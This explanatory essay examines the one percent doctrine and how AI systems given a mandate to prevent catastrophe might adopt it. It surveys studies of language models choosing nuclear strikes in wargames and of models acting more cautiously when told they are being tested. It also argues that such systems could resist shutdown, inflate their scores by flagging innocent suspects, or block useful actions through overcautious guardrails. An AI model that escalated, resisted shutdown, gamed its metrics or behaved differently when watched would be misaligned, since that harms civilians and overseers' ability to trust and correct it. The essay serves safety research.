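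Governments worried about a rival's weapons usually have less drastic options than invasion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In 25 of them, the model advised a real country on whether to intervene against another state's nuclear programme. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, chose the strongest intervention more often than any other model, in 9 percent of its answers, while Claude chose it in fewer than 1 percent. Every model chose a middle option most often, in 51 to 67 percent of its answers.

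This is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Each of these prompts contained a sentence that the study classifies as an existential threat, but the typical sentence says only that nuclear proliferation "presents a significant threat to global security", which falls far short of national extinction. The middle option could also be forceful. In the study's worked example, an unstable regime has bought bomb materials on the black market, and the middle option is to sabotage them covertly, which still means attacking first.

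The same example appears to swap the texts for the weakest and strongest options. If the data contain the same error, each affected scenario could shift a model's result by up to 4 percentage points, which is a lot when the highest figure is 9 percent.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose the strongest intervention 22 percent of the time for Israel, 9 percent for the United States and 3 percent for Germany. They may have been following Israel's record of such raids, since Jensen and colleagues found that models often reasoned from a country's known policies.

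### When hesitation means destruction

Payne gave models a much more urgent threat. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In the first-strike scenario, intelligence agencies report with high confidence that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours. The briefing adds that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Playing against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4 because "the window for preemptive action is closing". No other model deliberately chose that option in any game. Gemini had some evidence besides the briefing, since its opponent had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row.

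Claude noticed that another part of its instructions said the intelligence had significant gaps, and it reasoned that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It instead opened by pulling its forces back to their starting positions, and eventually won.

An attack that is almost certain and hours away is a case for preemption, so Gemini's choice isn't evidence of how it would respond to a one percent chance of attack. The choice does show how much a model's decision can depend on whether it treats its briefing as reliable.

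GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it won none of its four games against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games it played. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used them in every game. In one of these games it wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", then ordered several nuclear strikes six turns later.

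The deadline may not explain the whole change. The games with deadlines also had different stories, some with higher stakes, such as the survival of the government. When time ran out, the side with more territory won, so a model that was behind on the last turn had nothing to gain by waiting.

None of the models ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn than escalation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was bad play under the game's rules, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would encourage other challengers.

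The games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level option, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. Accidents twice put GPT-5.2 in a full nuclear war. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below. In the other it had ordered tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", three steps below.

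GPT-5.2 therefore risked all-out war without ever choosing it. If accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, ordering those tactical strikes carried a 1.7 to 5 percent chance of an attack on the enemy's cities. A leader who applied the one percent rule consistently would have to treat that attack as certain too.

Jensen and colleagues measured the effect of threatening language more carefully, by adding two sentences to otherwise identical crisis scenarios. One said that the situation endangered the country's survival, and the other typically said that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Together they raised the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons from about 16 percent to 24 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 13 to 17 for GPT-5.2, and from 21 to 25 for GLM-4.7, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no clear change.

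Nearly all of those answers were threats rather than attacks. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the results can't show whether the models were responding to the danger or to the hint that a nuclear strike was a respectable option.

### Why the same model looks peaceful in one test and ruthless in another

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never in Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised one side in the last round of a board game. Their side had nuclear weapons, and the other had none and could not retaliate. In one version, their side was so far ahead that it would win anyway, yet GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

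| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | In 17 percent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Hold more territory when time runs out | In every game |
| Touchent, already winning | Win a board game against a defenceless opponent | In all 30 English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real nuclear-armed country in a crisis | In fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers |

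In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 justified launching by saying that it "eliminates all residual risk". This is the closest any result in these experiments comes to the one percent doctrine, because the model destroyed a country to remove a danger that hardly existed. But Touchent's instructions, like Cheney's remark, left out the harm that the response would do. They described a leadership that expected to win, and never mentioned civilians. Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it brought up moral considerations anyway, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

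Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap. Payne's and Touchent's experiments were games with a winner, and their rules rewarded escalation. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios had no winner, and a model could threaten nuclear force without having to carry out the threat. GPT-5.2 made such threats in 15 percent of its answers. The games may therefore measure how well a model plays and reveal little about the advice it would give a government. That is only partly reassuring, because a government would also give a model goals, and some of these models pursued theirs with very little hesitation.

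Another difficulty is that Touchent presented the decision as a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A test that gets around these refusals leaves out one way a model might avoid a catastrophe. But anyone who wanted a model's help with a real strike could also call it a game.

Multiple choice is tidier but can leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. The black-market scenario mentions diplomatic and economic measures, yet none of its three options includes them. DeepSeek-V3.2 once chose a nonexistent option "D" and recommended diplomacy, which the study counted as a failure to answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of their answers about escalation and 39 percent of the rest. They usually proposed combining the listed options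 or attaching conditions to them.

The answers were also unstable. Only 43 percent of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency doesn't guarantee safety, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Five runs are too few to find rare behaviour. If a model orders a strike one time in a hundred, testers need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

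Small changes in wording can matter more than the facts of the crisis. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an English prompt, it launched 37 percent of the time if told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English. In the 2026 experiment with 20 models, Chupilkin added one sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

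This makes a low score on an obvious safety test weak evidence of what the same model would do in a military planning office. The models were not necessarily hiding anything, since a model could reasonably take the sentence as a hint about which values to apply.

### An experiment that would test the one percent rule

None of these experiments varied the probability of the threat. Chupilkin's Iraq case always presented the weapons as a possibility, Payne's first-strike briefing made the attack look nearly certain, and Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a danger but not its likelihood. A model that strikes in such a test may be following the one percent rule, may have judged that the threat is probably real, or may just be inclined to strike.

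A direct test could reuse the earlier example, in which a threat would kill a million people and a strike would remove 80 percent of the danger. The tester would vary the chance that the threat is real and the number of people the strike would kill. The table shows what a model should do if it minimises expected loss and what it should do if it follows the one percent rule.

| Chance that the threat is real | Expected loss: strike kills 1,000 | Expected loss: strike kills 40,000 | Expected loss: strike kills 200,000 | One percent rule, all three strikes |
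|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percent | Don't strike | Don't strike | Don't strike | Rule doesn't apply |
| 0.5 percent | Strike | Don't strike | Don't strike | Rule doesn't apply |
| 2 percent | Strike | Don't strike | Don't strike | Strike |
| 10 percent | Strike | Strike | Don't strike | Strike |
| 40 percent | Strike | Strike | Strike | Strike |

The most informative test case combines a 2 percent chance of attack with a strike that kills 200,000 people, because the two methods disagree most there. A model that follows the rule would be no more willing to strike at 40 percent than at 2 percent. The tester would also need a version with no threat, to identify models that strike regardless of the facts. Some models might refuse every strike, which would be consistent with a moral ban on killing people who have not attacked anyone.

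Running each of the 15 combinations 100 times would take 1,500 answers per model and measure each strike rate to within about 10 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues collected more than 47,000 answers per model, so a study of that size could also include variations. One variation would offer a free inspection before the decision. A model that already treated the threat as certain would have no reason to choose it. Another variation would split a 2 percent threat into four reports of 0.5 percent each, to see whether the model stopped acting.

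The tester should also ask the model, in separate runs, to estimate the probability of the threat. Otherwise a model that acts on its own estimate of 50 percent instead of the stated figure would look as if it were following the rule.

If the model is given the numbers, the test might become an arithmetic exercise that a capable model would pass easily. A harder version would replace the numbers with intelligence files. Testers could invent thousands of countries, secretly arm 2 percent of those in one batch and 40 percent of those in another, and write satellite reports, intercepted messages and inspection results to match. The model would have to estimate the danger from the evidence and the base rate. Because the testers would know which countries were armed, they could count the model's false alarms and missed threats, which nobody has been able to do for real preventive wars.

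The model should also have to act, because a score out of 100 doesn't commit it to anything. In a simulation, it could send inspectors, wait for another report or launch the strike itself. Half the runs could add an instruction to prevent an attack, to test whether that goal alone makes a model strike when the threat is less likely.

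## How an AI told to prevent catastrophe could inherit the rule

A prevention mandate is a goal, given to an AI system, of preventing some class of catastrophe, such as a nuclear attack or an engineered pandemic. The claim that an AI could inherit the one percent rule will rest mostly on argument until somebody tests whether such a goal makes a model strike on weaker evidence.

An AI told to prevent catastrophe could inherit the one percent rule without anyone intending it. Its goal might leave out the harm that prevention does, or the people running it might set its threshold for action too low. It might also pick up the reasoning from human strategists, or its speed might make force seem easy to use. Only the effect of speed has been seen in a real war, and that evidence covers only part of the argument.

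### A goal that leaves out the costs

In the earlier example, a war that kills 200,000 people, and saves 800,000 if the threat is real, has a break-even probability of 25 percent. If designers give an AI a score that counts only half of the deaths the war causes, that probability falls to 12.5 percent. If the score counts one death in 25, it falls to 1 percent, Cheney's threshold. If designers score the AI only on the catastrophes it averts, none of those deaths count, and any probability above zero would be enough to favor war.

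A system that ignored the harm its actions would cause would be more dangerous than a government following the one percent rule, because it would go to war even when the war was certain to kill more people than it saved.

The obvious remedy is to include the harms of war in the goal, but designers would have to think of them all in advance. They would surely remember deaths, but wars also ruin hospitals, provoke new weapons programmes and set precedents for other governments. The safety scheme in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar difficulty, because a human must specify which harm to avoid. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably by itself solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

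The system's operators would also need a way to count averted catastrophes. Nobody can observe a war that did not happen, so they would probably count something visible, like arrests or destroyed buildings. The system could then raise its score by finding more suspects, whether or not they were dangerous.

A low threshold could even turn the system against its operators. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gain power, and experiments in which models resisted shutdown. A system can't prevent catastrophes once it is off, and there would usually be at least a one percent chance that its operators would then miss a threat it would have caught. Under the one percent rule, it would therefore have to treat a shutdown as a catastrophe.

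The closest observation comes from Touchent's board game, whose instructions left out civilians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes launched nuclear weapons in the game, but rarely when it raised moral considerations unprompted. A model may therefore consider some of the harms that its goal omits, though depending on that would be unwise.

### Operators who fear a missed threat

Even if the system's goal is complete, somebody has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts. An official who would get 99 times as much blame for a missed threat as for a false alarm has a personal reason to set the threshold at one percent. That threshold may stay in the software long after the official has left.

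The detentions after September 11 support the part of this argument about people. Officials would probably configure an AI the same way, though this is an inference.

An AI could apply the same low threshold to far more people. Suppose 10 of the 10 million people in a country are planning mass murder, and an extraordinarily good detector finds 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging only one in 20,000 innocent people.

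| | Dangerous | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | About 10 | About 500 |
| Not flagged | Almost none | About 9,999,490 |

Each flagged person has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. That is above one percent, so a system that follows the rule acts against all 510, stopping about 10 murderers and striking about 500 innocent people. If it scanned the world's eight billion people once, it would strike about 400,000 innocent people.

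The policy's value depends on what the strike is. If a detective visits each person flagged, the detector is well worth using. If a drone kills them, the policy saves more lives than it takes only if each murderer would otherwise have killed more than about 50 people.

A second check would help a great deal. Suppose investigators could clear 98 percent of the innocent people while wrongly clearing one murderer in ten. About 10 innocent people and 9 murderers would remain under suspicion, and the chance that each remaining suspect was dangerous would rise from 2 percent to 47 percent. A system that already treated every flagged person as certainly dangerous would have no reason to run the second check.

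A shortage of staff used to limit how many people a government could wrongly act against. The FBI had too few agents to clear the September 11 detainees quickly, but this also limited how many people it could pursue. An automated system might have no such limit on arrests or strikes, even if people still had to do the checks.

### Learning from human strategists

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Bengio and colleagues argue that this plausibly leads models to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. If so, a model might also learn to fear a rival's growing strength.

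An AI could learn this from a lot of strategic writing. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, discuss why leaders might attack a rival's AI project. They describe how governments might reason, but a model trained on enough such descriptions could come to reason the same way.

The AI's training data would also include Eisenhower's contempt for preventive war, Walzer's example of soldiers peeling potatoes, and several long official reports on what went wrong in Iraq. It would therefore learn the case against the one percent rule more thoroughly than most officials have. Whether that case or the case for the rule influenced it more would depend partly on its later training.

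Existing models give more forceful advice to Israel than to Germany, which suggests that they may already absorb national habits, but this does not show that they have learned to act on small probabilities. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes writing in favour of preventive war, and compare how they respond to unlikely threats.

Bengio and colleagues propose to change how the training data presents such writing by separating facts about the world from records of what somebody claimed. An ordinary model learns to continue the sentence in which Cheney called for treating a one percent chance as a certainty. Their system would instead learn that Suskind attributed the sentence to Cheney, and would treat whether Cheney was right as a separate question. The system could then use the remark to predict what officials would do without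 adopting it as a goal. So far they have set out what the labelling must achieve, but not an algorithm that does it.

### Fast targeting in the Iran war

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the air force officer Patricia Brennan describes the system behind this pace. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, with Anthropic's model Claude as an extra reasoning layer. According to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, the government has also said in a federal lawsuit that it used xAI's model Grok to enable strikes on Iran.

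The military has a good case that these tools were useful. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI did in seconds work that once took hours or days. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said warnings reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes, which made American crews safer. Cooper also said the United States had achieved its military objectives in under forty days.

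Nine months later the war was still going on. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He says the targeting systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether hitting them will win the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) similarly concludes that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI's help.

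On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed US involvement to reporters, and press accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings.

One strike can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. People made them without AI in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies how the military already works. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

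AI can lower the bar for using force by reducing deaths, which is legitimate, or by leading officials to assume a reduction that may not happen. Suppose an air campaign would kill 2,000 people, half of them on the attacker's side, and would save 100,000 if the threat were real. The campaign would break even on expected lives if the threat had a 2 percent chance of being real. If AI protects the attacker's crews so well that almost none die, the break-even probability does fall to about 1 percent. But an official who also assumes that precise targeting will spare nearly everyone on the other side might expect only 100 deaths and put the break-even probability at 0.1 percent.

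There is evidence from the war that AI made striking faster, and some informed observers think leaders mistook speed for success. None of these accounts shows that easier targeting made Trump more willing to start the war. That is still only an argument, although governments have often gone to war because they expected it to be quick.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some people think extensive powers of prevention may be necessary despite their dangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

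Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one, any science student could have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have prevented it by confiscating all the glass.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes or stop one another from acting recklessly, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it harmed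 them greatly. He thinks it plausible that these few make up more than one person in a million, the rate in the detector example, which would be more than about 8,000 people worldwide.

To stop all of them, states would need to watch everybody. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" worn around the neck that sends video and sound to AI systems. When these systems detect suspicious activity, a human officer looks at the recording and decides whether to send the police. Monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of global economic output. States might also have to build such a system before they knew they needed it, because somebody could publish a recipe for mass destruction one week and somebody else could use it the next.

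He also mentions a cruder policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have a greater than 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

This resembles the one percent doctrine, but Bostrom's reasoning is more careful. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and writes that the case for surveillance and global government is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Under Cheney's approach, probability would stop mattering above one percent. Bostrom also acknowledges that such a system could help despots, enforce conformity and leave the world with a single government that no one could remove. He doesn't say whether it would be worth these risks.

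An AI told to prevent catastrophe could use Bostrom's argument to justify monitoring everybody permanently if it gave little weight to liberty. Someone could always invent a new "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum criticise the hypothesis itself. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The first point is true but may not help much, because one person would be enough if a weapon were easy enough to make. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises surveillance as a cure for every such danger, though a commenter replied that Bostrom himself discusses its downsides.

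In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes the opposite possibility, a "friendly world" in which technologies that make catastrophe easy to cause are extremely unlikely to appear. Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that scientists should explore everything forever. But he wants safety that preserves most of the benefits of a liberal society, for example by taxing dangerous technologies and rewarding protective ones.

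Universal surveillance could itself be a catastrophe. If there were a 5 percent chance that it would lead to a permanent tyranny, a system following the one percent rule would have to treat that tyranny as certain too. Surveillance on this scale would also flag hundreds of thousands of innocent people, even if the detector were almost perfect. Bostrom's human officers could question most of them before doing anything worse, so having the officers would make the system much safer.

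### Whether a calibrated system would need to round up

Many AI researchers would reply that a good system would never follow Cheney's rule. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 1 percent chance happen about one time in a hundred. A calibrated system that minimised expected loss would give a 1 percent chance a weight of only 1 percent, and would stay out of the war in the original example.

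This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would copy the rule exactly. But when the stakes are large enough, the same system would go to war without rounding up the probability. In the table, the war always kills 200,000 people and removes 80 percent of the danger.

| People the threat would kill | Break-even probability | Decision at a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25 percent | Stay out |
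| 10 million | 2.5 percent | Stay out |
| 100 million | 0.25 percent | Fight |
| 8 billion | 0.003 percent | Fight |

If a threat could kill more than 25 million people, a calibrated system would fight at a one percent chance, as Cheney's rule requires. If a threat could kill everyone alive, it would fight at one chance in 30,000, which is too low for Cheney's rule to apply.

The calibrated system is still better, because it revises its estimates as evidence comes in. Suppose inspectors would miss a real threat to all humanity only one time in a thousand. If they found nothing, the system's estimate of the chance of such a threat would fall from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent, and it would call off the war.

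This advantage shrinks as the stakes grow. If the system also counted a thousand trillion people who might live in the future, the war would break even at one chance in four billion, and inspectors would have to find nothing three times in a row to prevent it. At that scale, 200,000 deaths hardly affect the calculation, but the risk that the war itself causes extinction still could. The war removes 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk, so the system should stay out if the war would add more than that. A system that overlooked this danger would make much the same mistake as someone following the one percent rule.

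### Chances that nobody can check

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a real one percent chance from a much smaller one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can do this for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small ones. There are no comparable past cases of extinction from AI and no reliable theory of it, so the estimates are guesses.

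In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. Near the ends of the two groups' ranges, the guesses differed by a factor of at least 100. A government following the one percent rule would have to treat extinction as certain if it believed the typical expert, but could ignore the risk if it believed the typical forecaster.

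Track records can't settle who is right. In the essay's example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the honest forecaster had scored better. An AI that raised every risk below 1 percent to 1 percent could therefore pass any realistic test of calibration, even though every threat it assessed would justify action under the one percent rule.

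The essay also argues that scoring encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance suffers an infinite penalty if it happens. This distorts estimates less than it might seem. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5 percent.

The conclusion is that governments should not base policy on these numbers, particularly when a policy would impose heavy burdens on people who could reasonably reject the estimate. This is persuasive for the use of force. In the extinction example, the calculation favors war once the probability exceeds 0.003 percent, so an exaggeration too small to detect would be enough to start one. The conclusion is less persuasive for modest precautions such as inspecting an AI developer's security, which can be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. A government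 that refuses to name a number still has to decide whether to act, and if it does nothing, it is betting that the risk is small.

### Caution about a system's own actions

Worst-case reasoning can also make an AI safer, if the worst case concerns the AI's own actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that can block an AI's action before it happens. It checks the action against several theories of how the world works and rejects it if a pessimistic but plausible theory predicts too much harm.

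Suppose three theories fit the evidence. The first has a 60 percent chance of being true and puts the risk of harm from some action at 0.1 percent. The second has a 30 percent chance and puts the risk at 1 percent. The third has a 10 percent chance and puts it at 20 percent. The average risk is about 2.4 percent, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 5 percent would let the action through if it used the average, but would block it if it used the most pessimistic theory.

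The researchers tried this in a simulation with ten levers that paid rewards but could set off an explosion if a reward was too high. When the guardrail took even improbable theories seriously, it rejected almost every action. Few runs ended in an explosion, but the system earned little. The researchers list this excessive caution as an unsolved problem.

Such a guardrail and the one percent doctrine both start from a pessimistic theory, but they can lead to opposite decisions. A system with the guardrail doesn't strike if its own strike could plausibly end badly, while a government following the doctrine strikes if the enemy's plans plausibly could. If the guardrail is triggered by mistake, the system fails to do something useful, whereas a government that follows the doctrine on a false alarm kills people in a needless attack.

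That contrast holds only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where withholding one carries its own risks need separate analysis. A mandate to prevent catastrophe creates such a case. For example, if an AI runs a missile defence system and its guardrail blocks an interception because debris might hit a village, the missile may hit a city.

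Engineers also can't always build a guardrail that blocks only what it should. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for some policies, a guard that stops every forbidden output of a language model must also stop infinitely many permissible ones, and notes that these exclusions can create risks too. A guard that suppressed every dangerous statement about viruses might also suppress a warning of an outbreak. The proof does not show how often this would happen in practice.

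The 2026 design from Bengio and colleagues goes further by separating prediction from action. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world, even for avoiding harm, so it would have no mandate to prevent anything. It would only estimate probabilities, and separate software that people can inspect would decide how to act on them. If the design works, it would remove the incentive to find threats everywhere and make it easier to see who set the threshold for action. It would not control how people used the estimates, and the safety argument explicitly excludes deliberate misuse. An official could still order a strike on a rival after an honest predictor estimated only a one percent chance that the rival was building a bomb.
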